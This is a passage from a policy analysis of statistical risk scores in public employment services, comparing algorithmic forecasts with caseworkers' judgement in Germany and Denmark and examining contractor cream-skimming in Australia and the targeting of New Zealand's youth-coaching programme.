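Almost half of jobseekers said they were 100 per cent certain to find a job, but a third of those did not find one. Caseworkers were the most pessimistic, so they identified more of the people who stayed unemployed than anyone else did, but they also wrongly flagged almost twice as many people as the algorithm did.

Which of the three forecasters does best in this table depends on which mistake matters most and on the algorithm's cut-off, which an agency can change. The table uses a cut-off of a 50 per cent chance of finding work. Van den Berg and colleagues also adjusted the cut-off until the algorithm identified the same share of the people who stayed unemployed as the caseworkers had, about 57 per cent. It then wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who found work, compared with 38 per cent for the caseworkers. The caseworkers' lead in the table therefore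 came from flagging more people. Jobseekers' own estimates also beat the caseworkers' on this test.

The study supports the view that models predict better than caseworkers, but only modestly. The algorithm and the caseworkers disagreed about 40 per cent of the jobseekers. The difference in their overall accuracy implies that the algorithm was right in about 56 per cent of those disagreements and the caseworker in 44 per cent. The jobseekers' own predictions were about as accurate as the algorithm's.

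Caseworkers could still know something that the algorithm does not, even if they predict worse overall. To test this, van den Berg and colleagues put the forecasts from the algorithm, the jobseekers and the caseworkers into one regression, and found that the caseworkers' forecasts added a little information. Among jobseekers with the same yes-or-no forecast from the algorithm and the same forecast about themselves, those whom the caseworker expected to find work did so 10 percentage points more often than the others. The gap fell to about 7 points when the regression used the full probabilities from the algorithm and the jobseekers.

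Adding jobseekers' own estimates to the algorithm's forecast raised the share of variation explained from 8.4 to 13.0 per cent, while adding the caseworkers' forecast raised it only to 10.2 per cent. A jobseeker may know about a promised job that appears in no database. The best combined rule predicted work only if both the algorithm and the jobseeker did. It was right for 66.2 per cent of people, although the researchers fitted and tested it on the same sample. They suggest that agencies routinely collect these estimates through someone other than the caseworker. People might not answer honestly if they thought their answer would affect the help or the obligations they got.

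The people in the sample also differ from long-term welfare recipients. To qualify for unemployment insurance, they had to have worked recently, and the study left out anyone who had been unemployed in the three months before the current spell. Their work histories gave the algorithm plenty of data, and it might do worse for someone whose record shows only ten years of benefits.

### What caseworkers know that the records lack

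Danish evidence on that harder group is more favourable to caseworkers. Nielsen and Rosholm (2025), in *Knockin' on Employment's Door*, studied social assistance recipients whom job centres did not consider ready for work, many of them with physical or mental health problems. After each meeting, the caseworker rated whether the client would have a job within 12 months, on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". This rating was part of a longer questionnaire for caseworkers and clients. Nielsen and Rosholm report that the questionnaire predicted employment much better than a comprehensive set of administrative records, and that the caseworker's rating was by far the best predictor in it.

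The German and Danish results need not conflict. German caseworkers made a yes-or-no forecast from their first meeting with someone who had just lost a job, and much of what mattered was already in the employment records. Danish caseworkers could express degrees of confidence, and they were judging people whose illness or family trouble may have mattered more than their last job.

But the Danish caseworkers' predictions may have been accurate partly because the caseworkers influenced what happened next. Job centres assigned clients to caseworkers almost at random, using a rolling system. Nielsen and Rosholm measured each caseworker's optimism from their beliefs about other clients, and found that clients with a more optimistic caseworker had higher employment and earnings later. The study covered more than 10,000 pairs of caseworkers and clients, according to IZA World of Labor's *believing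 in clients*. One likely explanation is that optimistic caseworkers made more use of job-oriented activities. A caseworker who predicts that a client won't find work and then arranges nothing may help make the prediction come true.

*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) uses data from 2020 to 2023 to compare three ways into counselling in Flanders, where the employment service already had a risk score. Jobseekers were selected by the algorithm, selected by a counsellor, or chose counselling themselves. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people in the study. An agency can thus have a risk score for years while most people get help by other routes, and in that case even a perfectly fair score would change little.

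Ernst and colleagues also found that counsellors appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects that the score doesn't capture. This agrees with the German regression, where caseworkers added something to the algorithm. Their finding does not show that counsellors can also tell who would benefit most from counselling, which is a separate skill. According to Ernst's website, the same researchers and two others are working on a paper called "Risk or Responsiveness?".

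### How selective labels limit these comparisons

The records never show how people who got help would have done without it. This problem, called selective labels, affects tests of forecasts as well as the training of models. Van den Berg and colleagues knew whether each of their 1,158 people found work with whatever help the agency gave, but not whether that person would have found work without it.

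A caseworker's forecast can look wrong in a study because he acted on it. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm gives a woman a 50 per cent chance of finding work within six months. Her caseworker learns in the interview that she is depressed and correctly puts her chance at 30 per cent without help, so he sends her to a programme that raises it to 50 per cent. In a study of many such cases, half of the clients find work, so the algorithm's forecast looks perfect and the caseworker's looks too pessimistic, even though only he knew who needed the programme.

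The error can also go the other way. Suppose another caseworker wrongly thinks a man with a 50 per cent chance has only a 30 per cent chance, and therefore does nothing for him. If this neglect lowers his chance to 30 per cent, the caseworker's prejudice will look like good judgement. The Danish results give reason to think this happens in practice.

Van den Berg and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They point out that a caseworker could make two different but valid forecasts for the same client, depending on whether the agency tries to boost the client's motivation. They assume that caseworkers take this effort into account, so the study compares forecasts of what happens under the existing German system. Such forecasts are useful for planning a budget, but they don't show which clients would be stuck without help.

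The problem is more serious in Flanders, because the counsellors were choosing people for a service meant to change the outcome that the score predicts. If the people they choose take longer to find work than others with the same score, the counsellors may have spotted the harder cases, or the counselling may have taken up time that would otherwise have been spent applying for jobs. If counselling works well, the people chosen may do no worse than anyone else, and a simple comparison would not reveal the counsellors' knowledge.

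*What Works for the Unemployed?*, another Danish study, shows how badly selection can distort such comparisons. Job centres assigned jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random, and some caseworkers were keener than others on particular programmes, so two people with similar prospects could end up in different programmes by chance. On this basis, classroom training raised employment by 29 per cent two years after the job loss, among people whose assignment to training depended on which caseworker they got. An ordinary regression on the same population led to a different conclusion. It understated the benefit because the people caseworkers sent to training tended to have worse prospects in ways that the data did not record.

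That result is further evidence that caseworkers act on information missing from the files. It also suggests that a model built from those files would estimate the effect of job training incorrectly, and might underestimate the prospects of people who had taken it.

### Knowledge and bias in the same decision

A risk score would leave much of the bias found in Florida and Germany unchanged, because it would not be used to decide whether to stop a family's cash aid or how carefully to answer an email. It could change who gets help, but only by limiting the discretion that caseworkers also use to act on what they know. One caseworker may have referred a woman with a low score for help after noticing signs of depression, while another may have passed over a man with a high score on the assumption that someone with his surname won't turn up. Unless both record their real reasons, the agency cannot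 tell which of these decisions to prevent.

Making the score binding prevents both. For the newly unemployed in Germany, this would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since caseworkers' judgements added only modestly to the algorithm's accuracy. It could reduce accuracy more for people like the Danish recipients, whose caseworkers made better predictions than those based on the records.

Van den Berg and colleagues suggest a compromise: using the caseworker's forecast as one of the algorithm's inputs. The algorithm could then learn to discount caseworkers' pessimism about migrants, for example, if past migrants had done better than caseworkers expected. To do so, it would need data on origin, which the German algorithm did not use, and past outcomes that the pessimism had not affected. If caseworkers had given migrants less help because they expected little of them, the migrants' poor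 outcomes would seem to confirm the forecasts, and the algorithm would build the caseworkers' bias into the score.

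## Contracted employment services in Australia and the United States: cream-skimming under payment by results

Much of an Australian contractor's income depends on how many clients find and keep jobs, so its staff have a financial reason to favour some clients over others, whatever they know or believe about those clients.

### How a fee per job shapes the help people get

A contractor paid for each client who finds work must choose which clients to concentrate on and how much to spend on each. In the earlier example, help raises the chance of work from 80 to 82 per cent in group A, from 50 to 60 in group B and from 15 to 22 in group C. If the government pays $1,000 for each client in work, the contractor earns an average of $820 from a place filled by someone from A but only $220 from a place filled by someone from C, so it has a financial incentive to cream-skim.

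Parking depends instead on how much help improves a person's chance of work after they enroll. For someone in group C, help raises that chance by 7 percentage points, which adds $70 to the contractor's expected income. If the help costs $500, the contractor can expect to lose $430 by giving it. It earns more by giving no help and collecting the fee for the 15 in 100 who find work anyway. It also has little reason to spend money on group A, since it would collect 80 fees for every 100 people without helping anyone.

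These sums show only the direction of the financial incentive. Contractors also worry about their ratings and about losing the contract, and many of their staff want to help their clients.

### The Job Seeker Classification Instrument

Australia has tried to offset these incentives by paying more for clients who are harder to place, identified partly by their score on the Job Seeker Classification Instrument. The instrument has been in use since 1998, according to Parliament of Australia's *Gateway to services*. Contractors replaced the government's own employment service the same year.

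People complete a questionnaire when they first claim unemployment benefits, and about two-thirds do so by phone. It scores about eighteen factors, including age, recent work, schooling, English, health, housing, transport and criminal record, and adds up the points. The total reflects how likely a person is to leave income support within 12 months, as Parliament of Australia's *Genesis and context for this inquiry* explains.

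Under jobactive, the contract that ran from 2015 to 2022, a low score put a person straight into Stream A. A higher score led to a longer assessment, which could place them in Stream B or C. The stream affected what the jobseeker had to do and what the contractor could earn. *The Category Game and its impact on Street-Level Bureaucrats and Jobseekers* (O'Sullivan, McGann and Considine, 2019) lists outcome payments of A$1,550 in Stream A and A$5,500 in Stream C for someone unemployed for less than two years.

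Workforce Australia replaced jobactive in July 2022. People with low scores now usually look for work through a website, and those with higher scores go to a contractor. Contractors therefore no longer serve many of the easiest clients, and the government no longer pays job fees for them. A contractor receives A$1,200 when a new client starts and can claim A$750 every two years for the client's progress towards work. When a client's job lasts 4, 12 or 26 weeks, the contractor earns between A$240 and A$5,000, depending on the length of the job, whether the client left income support entirely, and how disadvantaged the client was. The contractor also earns a bonus of A$1,000 to A$4,000 for clients who had been unemployed for more than two years.

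The score misses many of the difficulties claimants face. *Gateway to services* cites the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which compared the questionnaire with a national health survey. The survey estimated that 42 per cent of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, had a mental illness, but only 16 per cent reported one in the questionnaire. Some claimants feared that disclosing a problem would affect their payments. Contractors told the parliamentary inquiry that people typically took two to four meetings to begin revealing all their difficulties.

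A contractor therefore soon learns things about its clients that the score does not reflect. It can use that knowledge to help them, to decide which clients aren't worth the effort, or to ask for a client to be classified higher.

### What contractors did with the streams

O'Sullivan and colleagues spent 18 months studying four jobactive offices, interviewing staff repeatedly about 106 clients. Centrelink decided each client's stream, but staff at every office questioned its decisions and often worked to change them. They sent clients to a doctor for evidence and coached them on what to tell Centrelink. Two offices used psychologists to support the case for reassessment.

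Nine of the 106 clients moved to a higher stream. Another seven moved to a different programme, such as the one for people with disabilities, and eight had their official work capacity reduced. The researchers found no case in which an office tried to move anyone to a lower stream.

A lower assessed work capacity could also reduce the hours a client had to work for the contractor to earn the full fee. Normally the client had to work enough hours to leave benefits, but if Centrelink had assessed the client as able to work only part-time, about 15 hours a week could be enough. In one case, an office earned the full fee for a homeless man by persuading him to turn his voluntary work into eight hours a week of self-employment.

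Some of these changes corrected mistakes. One consultant described a client in Stream A, the stream for people closest to work, who turned out to be living in a swag (a canvas bedroll). Reassessment could also spare clients from requirements they could not meet. O'Sullivan and colleagues accept that empathy was part of the motive, and they treat the success of so many requests as a sign that the original classifications were often wrong. But because offices asked only for upward corrections, the government would pay more even if it granted only justified requests.

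Other moves look more like parking. Staff encouraged 15 clients to apply for temporary exemptions, usually on medical grounds. An exemption protected the client from sanctions and the office from a poor rating, but the office then had no duty to help the client and could earn nothing for finding them a job. At one office, 45 of 99 Stream C clients were suspended in this way at the same time, though staff had not suggested all of these exemptions. Moving a client to the disability programme earned no fee, but it freed a place for someone more likely to earn the office one. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe this as a more efficient form of parking, though some of those clients may have received better help in the other programme.

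Sansone and Zhu cite this study when they warn that contracted staff may favour people who are easier to place. The study is better evidence for reclassification than for cream-skimming, because the researchers did not measure how much help easy and hard clients received. They also chose offices from a list of the 29 best performers with Stream C clients in two states, so their figures do not show how common these practices were nationally. *Good Clients and Hard Cases* (McGann, O'Sullivan and Considine, 2025), which also draws on 18 months of fieldwork at four Australian offices, emphasises that staff sort clients into types of their own when deciding who gets which support or sanction.

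### The official reviews

Official reviews have reported cream-skimming and parking for much of the contracted system's history. The Productivity Commission's 2002 review found that many people in the programme for the most disadvantaged jobseekers got little help. The Parliament of Australia's *Rebuilding Employment Services* (2023), a House of Representatives committee report, reached a similar conclusion about the whole system.

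The committee's chapter *Critique and analysis of the current Australian system* gives little reason to expect that better prices would fix the problem. In the early contracts, the government introduced outcome payments partly to encourage help for people with high needs, but contractors concentrated on those closest to work. The government responded with more monitoring, which raised costs and had limited success. The committee concluded that cream-skimming and parking were "almost unavoidable" in such a market.

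That conclusion rests mainly on earlier research and on submissions from contractors, welfare groups and academics, several of whom had a stake in how the government pays for these services. The committee did not estimate how many people contractors had parked, or how many more people would have found work without parking. It reported that a quarter of people in Workforce Australia had been in employment services for at least five years. Parking could explain this, but the same thing would happen if contractors tried hard and their help did not work.

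### Weaker selection than expected in the United States

The American evidence is better on this point, because researchers could compare people who were offered help with similar people who were not. The Job Training Partnership Act funded training for poor and unemployed Americans from 1983 to 2000. Local centres chose which applicants to train, and could earn extra money if their trainees did well on measures such as employment and wages. Critics expected the centres to favour applicants who would have found work anyway. In the late 1980s, a national study randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites to the programme or a control group.

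Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used this experiment to test the incentives and found that centres responded to the performance measures. But those measures, taken soon after training, were only weakly and sometimes negatively related to the programme's long-run effect on earnings, so a centre could score well without helping its trainees much.

They also found that cream-skimming had little effect on the programme's total benefit. This can happen when training helps easy-to-place and hard-to-place clients by similar amounts. If the programme in the invented example had raised everyone's chances by 6 points, a centre that picked only group A would have produced as many extra jobs as one that picked only group C, but it would still have left out the people with the greatest need.

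Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, found that caseworkers at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to favour applicants with poorer prospects, despite financial incentives to do the opposite. Heckman and Smith later showed that much of the selection happened before caseworkers made any decision, because many eligible people did not know about the programme or did not apply. Part of what looks like cream-skimming in a list of participants may therefore have little to do with staff.

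The same may not be true of Australian contractors. The American centres competed for bonuses that made up a small share of the programme's budget, while more than half of contractors' funding under jobactive depended on outcomes. Caseworkers who want to help the worst-off may be more willing to do so when it puts a modest bonus at risk than when it threatens their office's income.

Bell and Orr (2002), in *Screening (and Creaming?) Applicants to Job Training Programs*, tested whether staff could pick the applicants who would gain most from training. In the 1980s, seven states trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Staff rated the applicants before a lottery allocated places, so the researchers could compare people with similar ratings who did and did not get a place. The ratings did not predict well who gained from the training. The private knowledge that Flemish counsellors seemed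 to have about jobseekers' prospects may therefore not help them choose whom to train.

### Three uses for a risk score

A government could use a score to decide whom contractors must serve, as New Zealand does with a risk rating in its contracts for youth coaching. The rule works best where contractors would otherwise choose their own participants, as the American training centres did. It would change less in Australia, where Centrelink already refers clients to contractors, who cream-skim mostly by giving some clients more attention than others.

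The government could also pay more for high-risk clients. In the example, if costs are ignored, a contractor will be indifferent between the groups when each place brings in the same $820. The fee for C would then be about 3.7 times the fee for A, as worked out earlier.

| Group | Chance of work with help | Fee that makes a place worth $820 | Added fee income from helping one client |
|---|---|---|---|
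| A | 82% | $1,000 | $20 |
| B | 60% | $1,367 | $137 |
| C | 22% | $3,727 | $261 |

Costs change the answer considerably. If help costs $500 for each person in C and almost nothing in A, the fee for C has to rise to $6,000, because the contractor must recover the cost of helping 100 people from the 22 who find work. In general, if p is the chance of work with help and c the cost of help per person, the fee for C must be

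(p_A × fee_A + c_C − c_A) / p_C

The government has to estimate all of these numbers in advance. The parliamentary committee thought fixed prices would almost always be too high or too low, partly because jobs become easier or harder to find over a contract of several years.

Jobactive paid about 3.5 times as much for a Stream C client as for a Stream A client, close to the ratio in the example. In the four offices that O'Sullivan and colleagues studied, between 6.7 and 10.6 per cent of Stream C clients had reached 26 weeks in work. At A$5,500 for each client who did, a Stream C client was worth an average of roughly A$370 to A$580 in fees. A Stream A client with a 24 to 38 per cent chance of reaching 26 weeks was worth the same. These figures ignore the higher fees for people unemployed for more than two years and the smaller payments for jobs that ended early. The four offices were among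 the best in the country for Stream C clients, so elsewhere the higher fee probably made up for less of the difference between the two groups' chances of reaching 26 weeks.

A third use, proposed by Sansone and Zhu, is to check which clients contractors help. Australia already does something similar with results. Under jobactive, the government rated each office on whether its clients did better or worse than a regression predicted, so an office with an easy caseload did not automatically look good. The government could also break down the servicing rates in Workforce Australia's performance framework by risk score, but help is harder to audit than results because ten rushed appointments might raise those rates more than two useful ones.

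### What a finer score would and would not fix

Any system of bands gives contractors a reason to pick the easiest people within each band. Suppose half of group C have a 34 per cent chance of work with help and the other half have 10 per cent. At the same fee of $3,727, the easier half bring in an expected $1,267 each and the harder half $373. A contractor will now prefer the easier half of C to group A, and group A to the harder half of C. Choosing the easier half will still count as serving the high-risk group. According to Parliament of Australia's *Commissioning, funding and regulatory culture*, the economist Jeff Borland told the inquiry that classifying jobseekers into categories does not fully capture the differences between them.

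A finer score would reduce this problem. If it could tell the two halves apart, the government could pay $2,412 for one and $8,200 for the other, and both would again be worth $820. Machine learning may not be essential for this. The existing instrument already produces a number, and the government loses some of its detail by sorting people into a few bands, so it could first try tying fees more closely to that number. Sansone and Zhu's model would add more detail, but in their study machine learning improved accuracy little for unemployment benefits. No score would remove the problem, because staff will still notice things in an interview that are missing from the records.

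The effect on reclassification is harder to predict. Moving someone from A to C in the example raises their value to the contractor from $820 to $3,056, which gives the contractor a strong reason to try. If the fee rose in many small steps, moving a client up one step would be less tempting, but a contractor could still gain by moving a client up several. A model that uses benefit records would also rely less on what clients say in a short phone call. But contractors influence some of those records. They help clients obtain exemptions and assessments of reduced work capacity, and they report missed appointments, which can lead to the sanctions that Sansone and Zhu use as predictors.

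The government could prevent most reclassification by finalizing the score on the day of referral, but this would also make errors permanent, including low scores for people who had not yet mentioned a mental illness. Letting an independent assessor revise the score is fairer to those clients, but it again gives the contractor an incentive to collect only evidence that would raise the score.

However accurate the score, parking would hardly change, because the contractor's decision depends on the programme effect, which a risk score doesn't measure. Help for group C costs $500 per client. Even with the $6,000 fee, a contractor that helps a C client can expect $1,320 in fees, or $820 after costs. One that does nothing can expect $900, because 15 per cent of C find work without help. The fee would have to exceed $7,143 before helping paid better than parking. For every 100 clients, the government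 would then spend about $157,000 on 22 successful clients to get 7 extra jobs, while the help itself would cost $50,000.

Paying more up front avoids part of this expense, but it gives contractors no direct reason to use the money well. The committee favoured a mix of the two, in which outcome payments would make up no more than about half of contractors' income and would still vary with jobseekers' disadvantage. It admitted that it lacked the data to settle the details.

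### The system in 2026

About 720,000 people use Workforce Australia, which has 56 contractors and costs around A$2 billion a year, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The government plans to replace the classification instrument and divide the service into three streams: online help and brief support for people closest to work, contractors for those moderately close, and intensive services for those furthest away. It wants community organisations to play a larger part in the intensive stream. Payments will differ between streams and give more weight to active support and progress towards work. Public consultation closed on 31 July 2026, according to the department's *Employment services reform* page, and the detailed design is still to come.

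Paying for active support could reduce parking if the department can tell real support from recorded appointments. But with three streams paid at different rates, contractors could still cream-skim within each stream and would have a reason to seek higher classifications for their clients. The parliamentary committee had proposed that a public agency assess everyone not suited to online services, and reassess clients whom contractors sent back. Independent assessment is probably worth having, since contractors would otherwise set their own fees. But it did not stop contractors from seeking higher classifications under jobactive, where Centrelink made every decision and contractors learned what evidence it wanted.

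## New Zealand: a benefit-risk rating decides which school leavers get a youth coach

New Zealand's youth-coaching contractors, unlike Australian contractors, find most of their own clients, and the government uses a risk score to limit whom they may enrol.

The programme, Youth Service NEET, began in 2012. It offers a coach to people aged 16 or 17, and to some aged 15, who are not in employment, education or training (NEET) or are likely to become NEET. It is voluntary and open only to people not yet on a main benefit. The Ministry of Social Development, which runs the benefit system, pays community organisations to provide the coaches.

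### What the rating predicts

The Ministry of Social Development's model estimates how much time a school leaver will spend on a benefit at ages 18 and 19. The ministry calls the result a Service Level Intensity rating, and until 2020 called it a risk rating. The ministry's *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025) also describes the target as a yes-or-no question of whether a person will have received a main benefit for over three months before turning 19. The model uses time on benefit as a proxy for being NEET (not in employment, education or training) because the ministry holds no information on time spent in work or study. A teenager who neither works nor studies but lives with his parents and never claims a benefit would therefore count as a good outcome.

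Sansone and Zhu's model relied mostly on how long people had already been on income support. Few 16-year-olds have that history, so New Zealand's model uses their parents' instead. It combines this with age, sex, exam results, truancy, the reason for leaving school and a measure of how disadvantaged the school's pupils are. Until 2025 it also used contact with Oranga Tamariki, the child-protection agency.

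*How our Youth Service for NEET works*, a Ministry of Social Development leaflet for the public, reports an AUC of 0.79 for the 2020 version of the model and a "lift" of 3.22 for the tenth of school leavers with the highest scores. This means that the top tenth includes 3.22 times as many of the people the model is meant to identify as a random tenth would, or about 32 per cent of them.

The ratings run from very low to very high, although the leaflet shows only four bands and stops at high. Malatest International's *NEET (not in education, employment or training) Trial services evaluation* (2019) lists what put people in the top two bands at the time. People could be rated high if they had left school before the end of the year or if benefits had supported their family for most of their school years. Those rated very high usually also had a condition such as a conduct disorder, or had already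 been on a benefit themselves.

### From school records to a phone call

When someone aged 15 to 17 leaves school, the Ministry of Education sends their school history to the Ministry of Social Development, which links it to the other records and runs the model. Rules then remove anyone who is the wrong age, already on a benefit or a current client of the youth justice system. If the rating is high, the computer system creates a referral and assigns it to one of 49 community providers or two government offices.

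The provider sees the person's contact details and rating, but not the school or family records behind the rating. It phones to explain the service and why the person was referred, and asks whether they want to take part. If they decline or cannot be reached, nothing more happens. If they accept, a youth coach assesses their needs and draws up a plan with them, and they can leave at any time. Someone wrongly rated as high risk faces little more than an unwanted phone call and perhaps a place on the programme, whereas a high score in Australia could lead to closer supervision and sanctions.

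The Ministry of Social Development's web page *How our Youth Service NEET works* justifies automatic referral on the grounds that it reaches people who would not ask for help. But most participants are recruited by providers through schools and the community, or approach a provider themselves. The provider then answers questions about the person's attendance, qualifications, health and contact with child protection, and the ministry returns the model's rating, which determines whether the provider may keep that person.

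Automatic referral also works badly for some of the people who need it most. Providers told Malatest International that the lists of school leavers were often out of date, and that the young people at highest risk had stopped engaging with school at a very young age.

### Parents' benefits and child-protection records

The use of family records drew objections. In 2018 a ministry official published an article about "Jayden", an invented 16-year-old. The model flags him, and a coach helps him train for construction work. A paediatrician's reply, *‘Your son Jayden needs our help’* (Denny, 2018), imagines the coach's phone call to Jayden's mother. She learns that a computer used her benefit history and any reports of her neglecting her children, all without her permission. The coach learns that Jayden left school to help care for his grandfather after a stroke, that his suspensions followed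 bullying, and that he has a learning difficulty.

Denny's point about permission is hard to answer. The ministry has legal authority to share the data, but it links and scores the records before the young person agrees to coaching, and the process has no step for parents to consent to the use of theirs. Denny also objects that the ministry's data cover only what has gone wrong in a family. For someone like Jayden, a good needs assessment could correct this, since the coach would soon hear about the grandfather. The data's limits matter more for a teenager whose troubles appear in no database, because a low rating can exclude him before anyone asks about them.

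Child-protection records are also a problem, because a report shows only that somebody was worried about a child, whether or not the worry was justified. Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), a review of algorithms across government, warns that historical data may contain biases and that algorithms using them could reinforce inequality. If neighbours and teachers report some families more readily than others, the children of those families will get higher ratings. In this programme a higher rating brings an offer of coaching, so the bias would benefit these children if coaching helps them, but would otherwise only label them as at risk.

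The child-protection data have not been available to the model since 2025, so the AUC of 0.79 may overstate the current version's accuracy. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without those records would show how much the ministry had gained from using them.

### Why the ministry narrowed the service

Dixon and Crichton (2016) carried out the first full study of the programme's effects, *Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service*, for the New Zealand Treasury. They compared 9,294 participants with similar young people drawn from a pool of 79,374 who had not taken part. Participants were up to 9 percentage points more likely to be in education, but the gap shrank to 4 points at 12 months and was no longer significant at 18 months. Two years after enrolling, 31 per cent of participants were on a benefit, against 27 per cent of the comparison group.

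Low-risk participants gained little, and only those at the highest risk seemed to benefit as intended. This evidence of the programme's effect gave the ministry a better reason to target by risk than most agencies have.

Dixon and Crichton also found that high-risk people made up most of the first participants, but their share fell to about half during 2013 and 2014. Providers could recruit pupils who were still at school. These pupils made up a third of all participants and were less likely to be high-risk. The high-risk share fell even though providers earned more for good outcomes among disadvantaged participants. Sansone and Zhu suggest using risk scores to set fees in much the same way. In New Zealand, the extra payment did not keep providers focused on the hardest cases, but it may have been too small, so this does not show that the idea must fail.

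From 2017 the ministry tried a different approach with three providers in and around Wellington. They could enrol only people rated high or very high, and received fixed funding and some money to spend on food or driving lessons. At two of the providers, each coach had only 10 to 15 young people. Everyone Malatest International interviewed reported some improvement. But the interviewers were less likely to reach people who had dropped out, and there was no comparison group, so the evaluation could not show whether the trial worked better than the usual service.

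The coaches did not trust the rating. They objected that it counted the average disadvantage of a school's neighbourhood against each pupil, and that it missed undiagnosed mental illness and crime that had not led to an arrest. The ministry raised some ratings when coaches sent more evidence, and let providers' views override the calculator. The coaches assessed 55 participants at entry and judged 31 per cent "seriously at risk" and 45 per cent "at risk", leaving about a quarter in neither group. The coaches may have recognised problems that had not yet surfaced, but nobody tested whether they or the calculator predicted better.

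### The new rules of 2020

The ministry extended much of this design to the whole country in 2020. It had already excluded people with a very low rating in 2016, and from 2017 it required half of participants to be rated medium or above.

| | Before 2020 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that qualify | Low to very high | High and very high |
| Young people per coach | 43 | 20 |
| Payment to providers | Fees for service, plus payments for outcomes that rose with the participant's disadvantage | Mostly funding for staff, plus payments when a participant stays in work for 31 and 182 days |
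| Average cost per participant | NZ$2,154 | NZ$5,195 |

Between January and April 2020, 3,100 young people had to leave the service because they no longer qualified. The cost per person rose because the ministry spent a similar amount on fewer people. It spent about NZ$15.7 million on the 6,532 people who started in the 2018/19 financial year, and NZ$15.5 million on the 2,917 who started in 2020/21.

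The ministry stopped varying its payments by risk because everyone who qualified now had a high rating. Providers no longer received more for harder cases, but fixed funding for staff also gave them less reason to look for easy ones.

The people who joined were clearly more disadvantaged than before. The share with at least a level 1 qualification, the lowest school certificate, fell from 62 per cent in 2012–19 to 37 per cent, even though far fewer were 15-year-olds, who had less time to earn one. The share referred to a mental-health service rose from 33 to 54 per cent. Some of that increase may reflect more teenagers using these services, since the share was already rising before 2020. There was no similar trend in offending.

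The number of people with these problems moved in the opposite direction. Multiplying the ministry's percentages by the number of starts gives these rough estimates for two three-year periods.

| | 2017–19 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| All starts | 18,465 | 6,867 |
| With a mental-health referral | 7,000 (38%) | 3,700 (54%) |
| With a record of truancy | 3,500 (19%) | 2,100 (31%) |
| With no qualification | 7,000 (38%) | 4,300 (63%) |

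Under the new rules, a larger share of the young people coached were hard cases, but the service reached fewer of them than before. The pandemic probably caused part of the fall. The rest came from halving each coach's caseload while the budget stayed about the same. The change is worthwhile only if more intensive coaching helps each person more.

### How the ministry measured the effect

Since nobody had allocated places at random, the ministry used propensity score matching. It used logistic regression to estimate each person's chance of joining the programme, drawing on a national research database that links records on schooling, work, benefits, health, offending, housing and child protection. It then paired each participant with the non-participant from the same calendar period whose estimated chance was closest, and treated later differences between the two groups as the effect of coaching.

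To check the matching, analysts tested whether a model could tell participants from non-participants. It easily distinguished participants from other eligible people, with an average AUC of 0.89. The average fell to 0.53 when the model compared participants with their matches, about what the analysts got by splitting the same people into two groups at random.

The groups can still differ in ways that no record shows. Suppose two 16-year-olds have the same grades, absences and family history, and a teacher sends one of them to a coach because he has begun talking about dropping out. He is more likely to leave school with or without the coach, but in the comparison his leaving will look like an effect of the programme. The data for 2013–16 suggest such a difference, because a year before the programme started, the comparison group was already about 2 percentage points more likely to be in education,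 employment or training. If that gap had persisted for the next two years, it would have produced a difference of about 2 weeks in the time spent in those activities.

### What coaching achieved

The ministry's main estimates cover the first two years after a person joined. Each figure is the participants' average minus the comparison group's, in weeks.

| Started in | Education, employment or training | Study only | Work only | On a main benefit |
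|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | −3.0 | −4.7 | −0.4 | +3.0 |
| 2017–20 | −3.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
| 2021–22 | −4.0 | −7.0 | −0.6 | +3.6 |

On these figures participants did slightly worse than similar people who had no coach from the programme. The differences in work are too small to distinguish from zero, so the shortfall comes from study, which the programme was mainly meant to increase. The last group's shortfall of 4.0 weeks has a margin of error of 3 weeks either way, so it gives no firm evidence that the programme got worse. (The group averages that the ministry published for the same people imply 4.6 weeks.)

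Study is also hard to measure. The data count pupils as studying while they are enrolled, even if they never attend. A coach who persuades a truant to formally leave school and look for a job would reduce his measured time in education without changing how often he was in class. After a year, participants who started from 2017 onwards had qualifications about a tenth of a level higher than their matches on a ten-level scale, which would be surprising if they had studied less.

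The Treasury study adds to the doubt because its education result conflicts with the ministry's, although both used matching and similar data. It found participants 4 percentage points ahead in education at 12 months, while the ministry found its 2013–16 group 4 points behind. Both studies found participants about 4 points more likely to be receiving a benefit after two years. Some coaches may have helped people claim money they were entitled to, or both studies may have missed the same hidden differences between participants and the comparison group. The comparison group may also have had help from charities or other agencies, in which case the estimates understate what coaching achieves compared with no help at all.

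Coaching results were least negative for people with high ratings. Among people who started in 2017–20, the two-year shortfall was 2.6 weeks for those rated high and 4.6 weeks for those rated low or very low. Only the 4.6-week shortfall was statistically significant, and the ministry describes the trend as weak. Even so, excluding people with low ratings should have improved the average result a little, and halving caseloads should have improved it further if smaller caseloads help.

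Results did not improve under the more expensive service. When the ministry split participants by contract rather than by cohort, the shortfall was 4.2 weeks for people who started in 2018–19 and 6.4 weeks for those who started in 2020–22. COVID-19 makes this comparison hard to interpret because lockdowns, which lasted longest in Auckland, kept coaches from meeting people face to face. The pandemic may well explain why the new service did no better than the old one, but it does not alone explain why participants fell behind their matches, since the comparison group lived through the same lockdowns.

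The Ministry of Social Development's summary, *Youth Service NEET impact evaluation*, is more favourable than the tables in the full evaluation. The summary describes the effects as mixed and reports that participants after 2020 were more likely than the comparison group to be employed in the first six months. According to the full evaluation, people who started in 2021–22 spent 0.2 weeks less in work than the comparison group over those six months. At the end of the six months, they were 1 percentage point more likely to have a job, with a margin of error of 3 points.

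The rating changed who got a coach, an effect Sansone and Zhu could not test in Australia. But eligibility, caseloads and payments all changed within a few months, so the shift towards harder cases cannot be attributed to the rating alone. The results do not show that those people benefited from being chosen, nor do they prove that coaching harmed anyone, since hidden differences could account for the gaps.

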